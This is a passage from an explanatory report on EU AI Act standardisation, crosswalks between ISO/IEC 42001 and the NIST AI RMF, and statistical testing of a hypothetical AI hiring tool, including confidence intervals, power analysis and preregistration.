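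EN 18286 also fits a little awkwardly into the EU's system for product standards. The 2025 request, as quoted by the European Commission, describes the presumption in Article 40 of the Act as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 falls outside that range because it places a duty on the company, not a requirement on the system. On a strict reading, Article 40 might not support a presumption for Article 17 at all. The amending regulation of July 2026 mentions standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations", which suggests that legislators think it does, but a court may have to settle the point.

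### When a company may assess itself

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on the market. For hiring tools, as for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does this itself, whether or not it follows a standard. It first checks its quality management system against Article 17. It next examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the system requirements. It then confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool match that documentation. EN 18286 helps a great deal with the first check and partly with the third, but the second depends mostly on standards that don't exist yet.

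A different rule applies to biometric systems. Suppose the company also sells cameras that identify people in a crowd by comparing their faces with a list. If it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full, it may either assess itself or use a notified body, an outside assessor designated under EU law. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.

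The "in full" condition strongly discourages the camera maker from departing from the standard. If the hiring company replaces two requirements of a dataset standard with its own method, it loses the presumption on those two points and has to justify its method. A camera maker that does the same loses the right to assess itself, even if its method is better, so it will probably follow the standard and keep its own method for later.

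The argument for the rule is reasonable where a standard describes exactly how to test a face recognition system and what result it must reach, because an outside assessor then has little left to judge. The argument is much weaker where a standard lets the company set the required result. A camera maker could then decide how many more mistakes its system may make with dark-skinned faces than with light-skinned ones, and certify that the system stays within that limit, without any outsider checking the limit or the certification.

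While only the quality management standard is cited, the camera maker can't apply harmonised standards on accuracy or human oversight, so it would need a notified body to assess the cameras. Each further citation brings the maker closer to being allowed to assess them itself. JTC 21 is therefore, in effect, deciding whether anyone independent will examine the cameras before they are sold.

Standards can have a similar effect for AI inside products such as machinery and toys, which already have their own safety laws. Some of those laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards avoid assessment by a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they build a high-risk AI system into the product.

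### The postponed rules

That regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, is better known for postponing the high-risk rules. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, although CEN and CENELEC did not expect to deliver their first standards until the second half of that year. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the regulation came into force, so companies had certainty about the delay six days before the old deadline.

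The legislators cite the late standards among their reasons, saying they made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also cite member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. JTC 21 is therefore not solely responsible, and the original date might not have held even if the standards had been on time.

The delay leaves people without protections the rules were meant to give them. In the earlier example, the gap in error rates denies 500 suitable women an interview each year, or about 670 over the sixteen months between the old date and the new one. Because the AI Act sets no limit for the gap, nobody can say how many of these women would have been helped if the rules had applied on time. Discrimination law applied to the tool throughout. Without the delay, the duties to examine the data for bias and to document the results would have applied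 too, and they could have helped a rejected applicant's lawyer.

The extra time helped some companies more than others. Firms that had hired staff and bought advice to be ready by August 2026 had paid for work that their competitors could put off. Waiting for the standards turned out to be cheaper, and firms that did so may well wait again.

Other parts of the timetable fit together poorly. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies appointed under the product safety laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the AI Act's rules for such products start to apply, so it will mainly help manufacturers who want an early assessment. The regulation also calls for new standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product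 laws. The drafters are supposed to base these on AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, but only one, on quality management, has been cited so far.

### The remaining drafts

In July 2026, Luxembourg's ILNAS still listed the other main standards for high-risk systems as under development. Records from several national bodies give later or more precise dates.

| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded step |
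|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry closed on 14 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |

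EN 18286 depends most on the risk management draft, which the working group finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission for comments before the enquiry. The Finnish standards body collected comments on the draft from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026), while the German one ran its enquiry from September to November (DIN, 2026). The cybersecurity draft was open for comments from mid-May to mid-July (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

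JTC 21 has reorganised the trustworthiness standard, EN 18229. In February it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. By the time of iTeh Standards' entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the first part covered only logging. ILNAS's July list has transparency as the second part and human oversight as a third. It includes no general standard on accuracy and robustness, but it covers only selected major projects and may have left one out. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 referred readers to part 2 for methods of testing accuracy. If the published edition kept that reference, it would direct the hiring company's engineers to a standard on transparency when they needed to measure wrong rejections.

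The drafts on datasets and bias are the furthest behind, and they matter most for the hiring tool. Experts worked on both for three days in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before any enquiry. The dataset standard refers to the bias standard for the Act's rules on finding and correcting bias, so a delay to the bias standard could also delay the dataset standard.

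EN 18286 was cited almost nine months after its enquiry ended, which allows a rough forecast for the other standards. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in August 2027, less than four months before the rules apply to hiring tools. If the dataset draft went to enquiry at the start of January 2027, it would be cited in the second half of December 2027, shortly after those rules start to apply. A draft that passes its enquiry could skip the formal vote and be cited sooner. But these standards could also take longer, because EN 18286 was the text the experts had found easiest to agree on.

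### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications when suitable harmonised standards are not available. These specifications bring the same presumption as a harmonised standard and also allow a camera maker to assess itself. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

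Late delivery alone arguably meets the deadline condition. The reasonable-time condition is harder to meet while drafts are in public enquiry, because CEN and CENELEC can reply that the standard is on its way.

In February 2026, the Commission said it might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct, but following it brings no presumption of conformity, so a camera maker would still need a notified body. Common specifications might force companies to adapt their procedures twice within a few years, because the Commission has to repeal a specification, or the part that overlaps, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. A company that departs from a common specification must also justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

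Waiting is probably better for logging and cybersecurity, where drafts have already gone out to enquiry. The case for a common specification is stronger for datasets and bias. If those drafts have not reached an enquiry by early 2027, the Commission could still adopt a short specification that names the measure of bias a hiring tool's maker must calculate and the test data it must use. The Commission would need to start soon, because the maker would want several months to run the tests before December.

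## Mapping a government framework onto a standard

The maker of the hiring tool may have to satisfy European authorities, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor and an American customer who wants it to use NIST's AI RMF. All three will ask how the company reviews its risks. A crosswalk, or matching table, can help the company keep one set of records instead of three. If it shows that a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and a subcategory of the AI RMF require the same thing, the company can use the minutes of one meeting as evidence for both.

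A good crosswalk also shows the company what it still lacks. Many tables can't do this because they record only that two items are related, as Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan explain in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477, 2024). These tables help readers find the right page, but readers still have to study both texts to learn whether the items are equivalent or merely overlap.

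### How to make a crosswalk

Mapping starts with identifying the exact version of each document, because names and dates can mislead. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 without deviations. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a European edition as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which a company could easily mistake for a revision, although its title refers to the same 2023 text.

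It also helps to write down who will use the crosswalk and why, what kinds of items it compares, which direction it runs and how thorough it will be. Scarfone and colleagues advise against recording every weak connection, because a table full of them loses its value.

The mapper then splits each text into single requirements. Clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, on treating AI risks, contains at least five: carry out the treatment plan, check that it works, deal with newly found risks, revise whatever isn't working, and keep records. A company might do only four of these, and a mapper who treated the clause as one item couldn't record that. But splitting takes time, and breaking a long document into its smallest items may produce more detail than anyone needs.

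After that, the mapper compares the requirements pair by pair and records the kind of match and the reason for it. A second person who knows both texts should check the work. Scarfone and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a representative sample early, so they can find a flaw in the method before the mapper has applied it to everything. They also recommend comparing the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals a relationship the mapper missed.

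### Five kinds of match

IR 8477 describes several ways to record a match, including one from set theory, the mathematics of collections and how they overlap. Suppose the hiring company already meets an item in a standard, and a customer asks about an item in a framework.

| The framework item is... | Meaning | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the standard's item | Both require the same thing, perhaps in different words | Show its existing evidence |
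| A subset of it | The standard's item includes everything in the framework item, and more | Show part of its existing evidence |
| A superset of it | The framework item includes everything in the standard's item, and more | Add evidence for the rest |
| Intersecting with it | They overlap, but each includes something the other lacks | Work out the overlap, then add evidence for the rest |
| Unrelated to it | They have nothing in common | Collect new evidence |

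A simple checklist would tick each of the first four rows, although the company has all the evidence it needs for only two of them.

The mapper must also state whether the comparison is based on the two items' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. NIST's frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy contain nearly identical sentences on managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect if the mapper compares their wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

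NIST wrote this method for cybersecurity and privacy documents. It works best when most items are equal or one contains the other, as with two editions of the same standard, and is less informative when texts merely overlap. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses the method to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with a large catalogue of security and AI controls. For clauses 4 and 5, on the organisation's context and leadership, every match is either "intersects with" or "subset of". An "intersects with" match shows a company that something may be missing but doesn't identify it.

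The "subset of" matches have a different weakness. Four of them, for clauses 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 5.1, refer to the same very broad control, which requires effective policies and practices for managing AI risk. Under the mapping, a company that meets this control also meets clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation's context, but it could have decent policies without having done the analysis that the clause requires. A mapper can avoid both problems by adding a column that describes the missing part in words.

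### Govern 1.5 and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST publishes a crosswalk, written by Microsoft, between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It lists the matching ISO/IEC 42001 clauses beside each AI RMF subcategory but doesn't record the kind of match. Under Govern 1.5, for example, an organisation should plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management process and its outcomes, define who is responsible, and decide how often to carry out the review. Microsoft matched this subcategory to clauses 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4.

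The table below compares the texts by what a company would actually do under each.

| Clause | What it requires | Overlap with Govern 1.5 | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | Assess AI risks at planned intervals or when something significant changes, and keep the results | The company regularly looks at its risks again | Intersects |
| 8.3 | Carry out the plan for treating risks, check that it works, revise it if necessary, and keep the results | The company checks the outcomes of its risk management | Intersects |
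| 8.4 | Assess a system's possible effects on people and society at planned intervals or when significant changes are due, and keep the results | The company regularly looks at those effects again | Intersects, but only slightly |

None of these clauses covers all of Govern 1.5. They also go beyond it, since Govern 1.5 is about planning and the clauses require the company to do the work and keep records of it. Another mapper might enter "no relationship" for clause 8.4, arguing that an impact assessment is a step in the risk management process, not a review of it.

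A large customer might send its own auditor to check Govern 1.5. If the hiring company produced only its records under clauses 8.2 to 8.4, the auditor would still have to ask for:

- a plan for monitoring risks between assessments, including how often someone compares the shortlisting rates for men and women;
- a review of the risk management process itself, which might examine why employers kept using the tool in April after the March test had found a gap;
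- the names or job titles of the people responsible for monitoring and for the review;
- the interval between reviews of the process, and evidence that the company has kept to it.

The company could probably find most of this in its ISO/IEC 42001 files, because other clauses fit Govern 1.5 better. Clause 9.1 requires it to decide what to monitor, how and when. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, with a programme that sets their frequency and responsibilities, and clause 9.3 requires regular reviews by top management. Clause 5.3 covers roles and responsibilities. Microsoft cited clauses 5.3 and 9.1 beside Govern 2.1, and clause 9.3 beside Govern 2.3, but none of them beside Govern 1.5. A company that trusted the table might show the auditor the wrong records, or write a new procedure when it already had a suitable one. The auditor would still need to check that the company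 monitors bias, since clause 9.1 lets the company choose what to monitor.

The mapper also has to decide whether to count the actions in NIST's Playbook. For Govern 1.5, NIST suggests incident response policies, channels for feedback from affected people, and ways for them to contest outcomes and opt out. Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require none of these. An auditor can't fault the company for ignoring voluntary suggestions, but the woman rejected in April most needed a way to contest the outcome.

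### Coverage in two directions

Companies often want a single figure for how much of a framework their certificate covers. That figure depends on the direction of the comparison, as this table of invented requirements shows.

| Invented requirement | In the framework | In the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool for bias before sale | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the test results | Yes | Yes |
| Name a person responsible for the tool | Yes | Yes |
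| Tell applicants that an employer uses the tool | Yes | No |
| Train staff | No | Yes |
| Hold a yearly internal audit | No | Yes |
| Hold a yearly management review | No | Yes |
| Keep a list of suppliers | No | Yes |
| Log the tool's decisions | No | Yes |
| Write an incident procedure | No | Yes |
| Control document versions | No | Yes |

The framework has four requirements and the standard has ten, with three requirements appearing in both. The standard therefore covers 75% of the framework, but the framework covers only 30% of the standard. A company that meets the standard has one more requirement to meet for the framework, while a company that meets the framework has seven more to meet for the standard.

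Even the 75% figure can mislead, because the missing requirement, telling applicants about the tool, may be the one applicants care about most. The percentage also depends on how finely the mapper splits the texts. If the mapper split the framework's bias test into three requirements, for sex, age and disability, and the standard included all three, coverage would rise to five out of six, or 83%, without any change to either text.

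### Who wrote the published crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists the crosswalks that NIST and others have made for the AI RMF. NIST staff check that each one reflects the AI RMF accurately and doesn't advertise a product. NIST says that a listing doesn't mean NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. A vendor who cites a listed crosswalk as proof that its certificate covers the AI RMF therefore claims more than NIST does.

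| Document matched to the AI RMF | Who wrote the crosswalk | Date on NIST's list | Text used | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | None | Final draft | Subcategories |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS/AI | August 2025 | Enquiry draft | Categories |
| AI Verify | NIST, jointly with Singapore | October 2023 | No version given | Categories |

Using a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 should do little harm, because its technical content was already settled. Using an enquiry draft is riskier. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system, and ISO had already published the finished standard when NIST listed the crosswalk. A company should check the crosswalk's clause numbers against the published edition before relying on them.

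NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* leaves 8 of the AI RMF's 19 categories blank, including all four under Manage. The hiring company can tell from these blanks that an impact assessment won't help it choose a bias metric, which falls under Measure 1, or decide what to do about the result. The matches are less precise. The crosswalk matches Measure 2's 13 subcategories, which cover subjects from fairness to security and environmental impact, as a group to a few clauses on carrying out the assessment and describing the effects.

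AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The crosswalk between AI Verify and the US framework was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). IMDA describes the two frameworks as "aligned", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* presents the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria.

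The table gives weaker support for that use. In NIST (2023), every category has a match, often a long range of items. The matches for Govern 4, which covers a culture that considers and communicates risk, include items 4.1 to 4.6 on safety and 7.1 to 7.9 on fairness. If the hiring company had completed the fairness items, it couldn't tell from the table which of them relate to its culture. The crosswalk is better understood as a reading list, and as a sign that the two governments wanted their frameworks to be compatible. IMDA later wrote a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's generative AI profile, and NIST hosts it (NIST, 2025).

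### How crosswalks go wrong

A common mistake is to assume that two provisions on the same topic call for the same work. Microsoft matched Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, to the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on assessing a system's effects on individuals, groups and society. The control on individuals and groups covers "potential impacts", so the hiring company might write several pages on how its tool could disadvantage women without counting how many women it shortlists. Those pages would address fairness, but they would not be the evaluation that Measure 2.11 calls for.

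That match is also to guidance rather than a requirement. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which a company may leave out if it can justify this. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them, which a company must consider but need not follow. In Microsoft's table, 9 of the 19 subcategories under Govern and 12 of the 22 under Measure match only Annex B. A certificate is poor evidence for these 21 subcategories unless the customer also finds out which controls the company chose and how it implemented them.

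Some errors in the table are clerical, and a second reader would probably have caught them. The entry for Map 1.4 labels item B.2.2 "Customers", but B.2.2 is about the AI policy and the guidance on customers is B.10.4. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches.

Crosswalks also remain in use after the texts they compare have changed. INCITS/AI supplied a revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance, in August 2025, and NIST marks its 2023 crosswalk to the standard's final draft as superseded. But NIST still lists a 2023 comparison with the proposed EU AI Act without that label, although legislators adopted a different final text in 2024.

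The revision of the AI RMF will affect every crosswalk on the list. The AI Verify table, for example, matches Govern 3, on diversity, equity and inclusion, to items under eight headings. If NIST deletes the category, those matches will refer to something that no longer exists. It would be worse if NIST also renumbered the remaining categories, because "Govern 4" in an old table would refer to a different text and a reader might not notice. A company can protect itself by recording the version beside every match and checking its crosswalk whenever either document changes.

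### Attempts at a single merged taxonomy

Matching every framework to every other becomes impractical as the number of frameworks grows. Eighteen frameworks make 153 pairs, but matching each one to a central list of risks or controls requires only 18 crosswalks.

Mapping documents through a central list saves work, but overlaps don't carry over from one crosswalk to the next. Suppose a framework requires a company to test for bias and publish the results, an item on the central list covers testing for bias and logging decisions, and a standard requires logging decisions and training staff. The framework and the standard each overlap with the central item but not with each other.

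*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presents the auditing firm Eticas's central list, which has 70 risk subcategories and is matched to 18 frameworks. The paper counts at least 74 existing AI risk taxonomies and argues that almost all of them only name risks. The Eticas list labels its matches as exact, close or narrow, which NIST's published crosswalks don't do.

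They also trace one risk, the leakage of personal data, from the frameworks to a graded test. They cite published benchmark results in which GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, revealed email addresses from its input in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Under the firm's severity thresholds, this earns an E, the worst grade.

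Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that mapping this risk once provides evidence for seven frameworks "at the conceptual level". Four of the seven matches are exact, but the match with the EU AI Act covers only attacks on confidentiality in Article 15(5). They record that the test used version 2.0.0 of the taxonomy. Version 3.0.0 has since broadened the risk to cover sensitive information in general, so an exact match with a rule on personal data may no longer be exact. Eticas also keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, so another auditor could use the same risk names and arrive at different grades.

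*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) merges ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act into eight areas of governance, so that a company can keep one library of controls and one body of evidence for all three. The paper applies the scheme to a medical decision tool and a credit-scoring system, but nobody has yet tested it in long-term use. The paper also cites an earlier project, UGAF-ITS, which reduced the same three documents to twelve controls for intelligent transport systems.

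Dhiman acknowledges that the documents can't be fully merged, because a certificate can't replace legal conformity and the documents classify risk differently. The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, whereas under the AI RMF the company judges how likely and how serious the harm would be in its own setting. The scheme therefore keeps a separate risk classification under each document. This seems right, and it means the hiring company can store its March test once but still has to explain it separately to each audience.

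Merging also requires the mapper to paraphrase, which can change a requirement. Dhiman summarises ISO/IEC 42001 as requiring an impact assessment for systems with high potential impact. The Bureau of Indian Standards text shows that clause 6.1.4 has no such threshold. A company that relied on the summary might skip an assessment that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would expect.

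## Testing and assessing an AI system inside the organisation

A crosswalk helps a company reuse evidence, but for most AI systems a team inside the company has to produce that evidence first. The EU AI Act lets the maker of a hiring tool assess its own product, and the AI RMF's Measure function mostly describes work that insiders would do. An outsider may read the results a year later and will want to know what the test found, when the team chose it, and why.

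Suppose the hiring company is preparing a new version of its tool, which uses another firm's language model to score applications.

### Describing the use and finding the risks

ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society. For example, a company may intend a tool that ranks job applications to be used for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every application. The company can also foresee that some employers will use the tool for warehouse jobs, or reject the bottom half of the list unread. It should either test those uses or tell customers that it hasn't.

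The list of affected people determines which groups the company can compare later. If the list doesn't mention that older applicants could lose out, the company won't collect ages for the test data, and its tests won't show how the tool treats them. ISO/IEC (2025) recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after sale, so the description also needs a date and a version number.

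The team then turns possible effects into specific risks. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management method to AI. The team identifies the risks, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and decides which to treat. For example, the hiring tool might change its decision when an applicant changes only the layout of a CV. That could hurt people who use an unusual template, including some blind applicants whose software produces plain text. Under Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF, an organisation should also document the risks it won't or can't measure. Outsiders can learn a lot from this documentation, though companies can easily skip it.

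### Choosing what to measure

According to NIST, many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. For a hiring tool, "accuracy" alone could mean several things. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. The paper uses hiring as an example. A business might want high recall, meaning the tool finds most of the suitable applicants, or high precision, meaning most people on the shortlist are suitable.

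Technical standards help with the method once the company has made that choice. ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), covers models that sort cases into classes, such as "shortlist" and "reject". It describes measures such as precision and recall, ways to keep test data separate from training data, and what to report. According to its catalogue entry, it has been due for revision since May 2024, and a replacement is in development.

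The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working well when conditions change. It covers only neural networks, the family of models that includes language models.

| Document | What it covers | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a model classifies cases | Which errors matter most, and how many are too many |
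| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | An overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Which changes to test, and how much worse the system may get |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods, which use mathematical proof | What to prove, and whether the proof's assumptions hold in real use |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (still planned in 2025) | Deliberate attacks, and data that differ from the training data | Probably the acceptable limits |

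The obvious way to assess the layout risk is the statistical method, in which testers change the layout of many CVs and count how often the decision changes. A formal proof would be stronger because it would cover every change within a defined range, but it is hardly practical for a large language model. The empirical method relies on observation and expert judgement, so experienced recruiters might review the strangest decisions and explain what went wrong.

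### Robustness of what, and to what

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but gives no metric or threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, analysed the Act, the standards and the research literature to work out what a company would have to demonstrate. They conclude that a company has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand, and that both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

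Two published studies of medical imaging show that "robust" can mean different things. Both used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease and measured how well it separated two groups of images before and after a disturbance. In the study on kidney cancer, researchers altered tissue images with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the study on tuberculosis, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American ones. A system could do well on either test and badly on the other, so a hospital would learn very little from being told only that a system is "robust".

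Tamponi and colleagues chose the two cases to make a point, so the comparison can't show how often the vagueness causes trouble in practice. But it makes it seem unlikely that one general standard could prescribe the right test for every system. They propose general standards supplemented by more specific ones for each field, and a repository where companies can suggest new methods. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission also expects a range of technical options for providers to choose from. The repository is a good idea, but companies would have an incentive to suggest methods that their own products pass. The standards bodies would have to remove unsuitable methods, and they are already late with the standards themselves.

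The hiring company can apply the distinction now. It can replace "the tool is robust" with a claim that a team can test, such as "the tool makes the same decision when an applicant changes the layout of a CV but not its content."

### Twelve failures in 400 tests

Suppose the company decides that the tool may change its decision in at most 5% of such cases. The team takes 400 applications, makes one copy of each with a different layout, and finds that the decision changes for 12 of them, or 3%. This appears to be well under the limit.

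NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 report, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 3% failure rate is exact for the 400 applications in that run, but it is only an estimate for the applications that employers will receive next year, and the company needs to know how far off that estimate could be.

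A common way to find out is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate (0.03), n is the number of tests (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh applications, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The tool's true failure rate could therefore be above the limit, although a rate nearer 3% fits the test result better.

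The choice of formula makes a difference. A simpler textbook formula gives 1.3% to 4.7%, which would put the tool safely under the limit, but it tends to be unreliable when failures are rare. A single failure matters as well, because with 11 instead of 12 the Wilson interval would end just below 4.9%. More tests would narrow the interval:

| Tests | Failures | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
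|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 1,600 | 48 | 3% | 2.3% to 4.0% |

Four times as many tests roughly halve the width.

These figures assume that the applications are a fair sample and that each test is independent. If the team had tested only 100 applications, each in four layouts, it would still have 400 results, but those from the same CV would tend to agree, so the real uncertainty would be larger. NIST recommends considering statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation within a question. When it compared 22 language models, it found that some pairs could differ clearly on a benchmark's own questions without a clear difference on the wider population of questions.

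An overall rate can also hide a problem for one group. Suppose women submitted half of the 400 applications and accounted for 9 of the 12 failures. The failure rate would be 1.5% for men and 4.5% for women, with an interval for women of about 2.4% to 8.3%.

### Who should set the limit and the sample size

The 5% limit determines how many applicants may lose out because of their CV's layout. Unless a law or regulator sets a limit, the AI RMF leaves the choice to the company. The engineers shouldn't make it alone, because they know roughly what the tool can achieve and could set the limit just loose enough for it to pass. Ideally, the executive responsible for the tool would approve the limit in writing, after hearing from customers and from people who can speak for applicants, such as a trade union or a disability group. The executive might still choose a lax limit, but an outsider could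 see who chose it and why.

Once the company has decided what counts as passing, the sample size is mostly a question for a statistician. Under a lenient rule, the tool passes unless the test shows that its failure rate exceeds the limit. The tool would pass with the 12 failures, and also with 9 failures in 100 tests, because that interval starts at 4.8%, below the limit. The company therefore benefits from testing less. Under a strict rule, the tool passes only if the whole interval is below the limit. The tool would not pass with the 12 failures, and the company would have a reason to run more tests.

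The strict rule seems right where the people at risk didn't choose the tool, but a good product can fail it. A tool with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only about 46% of the time with 400 tests, and about 88% with 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis, and the International Network recommends it for choosing the number of test items. Changing the layout of 1,000 CVs by computer costs little. If a recruiter had to judge each one by hand, a small firm might reasonably accept fewer tests and a wider interval, as long as it made that choice before seeing any results.

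### Running the test

In 2026, NIST has issued several documents on testing, all voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft, AI 800-2, on tests in which software gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers. Its practices fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the draft, such benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and are less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. They would suit the layout test but not a test of whether recruiters make better decisions with the tool.

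Before the final test, the team will probably adjust the instructions it gives the language model. If it tunes them on the same applications it uses for the final test, the score will overstate how well the tool works. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% only for the final test. A company with 2,000 labelled applications would then have 400 to 600 for the final test, fewer than the number needed according to the power analysis. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, so the company could reserve 1,000 instead, but it has to do so before tuning starts, because engineers can't move an application to the final set once they have tuned the tool on it.

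A well-run test can still differ greatly from real use. The company might buy a language model because it scores highly on a public benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but that score is weak evidence that the model can rank warehouse workers. Some models have also seen public benchmark questions during training. Automated testing may gradually lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily mark, such as whether two shortlists match, over whether either shortlist is any good. Under Measure 2.3 of the AI RMF, evaluators should therefore obtain results under conditions similar to those of actual use.

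In August, NIST published a draft of a more flexible method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It has four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, using several tests. For the hiring tool, a company might combine the layout test with a bias test and a trial in which recruiters use the tool on old vacancies. This should bring the assessment closer to real use. But two companies could follow the method and produce results that nobody can compare.

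### Measuring uplift

The recruiter trial is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Uplift studies are usually randomised controlled trials, which assign the system to participants at random. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released in November 2026, covers these studies.

The hiring company could recruit 60 recruiters, give the tool to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone to pick ten people from the same pile of old applications. If recruiters with the tool picked seven suitable people on average and those without it picked six, the uplift would be one suitable person in ten. The uplift could also be negative, for instance if recruiters trusted a bad ranking over their own judgement. A benchmark of the tool alone would not measure its effect on recruiters' choices.

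If most recruiters already use a general chatbot at work, a comparison group working with pen and paper would exaggerate the tool's benefit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues observe in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that the methods behind such trials are well established, but that researchers have paid too little attention to how those methods interact with the distinctive features of frontier AI. One likely difficulty is that the supplier may replace the language model before the company has recruited 60 people and analysed their choices.

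Governments care about uplift mainly because a model might help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, which is a matter for tests of frontier models. A trial is a lot of work for an ordinary product, and one with 60 recruiters would give a fairly imprecise result. But an employer deciding whether to buy the tool would probably learn more from the trial than from another accuracy score.

### Recording the test and deciding what to do

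The team could run every test properly and still mislead people by choosing which result to report, since each report would look fine on its own. With 400 tests, a tool with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass the strict rule by luck about 2% of the time. If the engineers tried ten independent sets of applications and reported only the best, the chance of at least one pass would rise to about one in six.

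Preregistration is the usual remedy. The team writes down and gets approval for its experiments before it starts testing the model, and the International Network includes a draft of the results report in what it should prepare. An outsider can then compare the plan with the final report. For the layout test, the outsider would need:

- the plan, with a date, the measure, the limit, the formula and the number of tests;
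- the applications and their altered copies, or a way to inspect them without breaching applicants' privacy;
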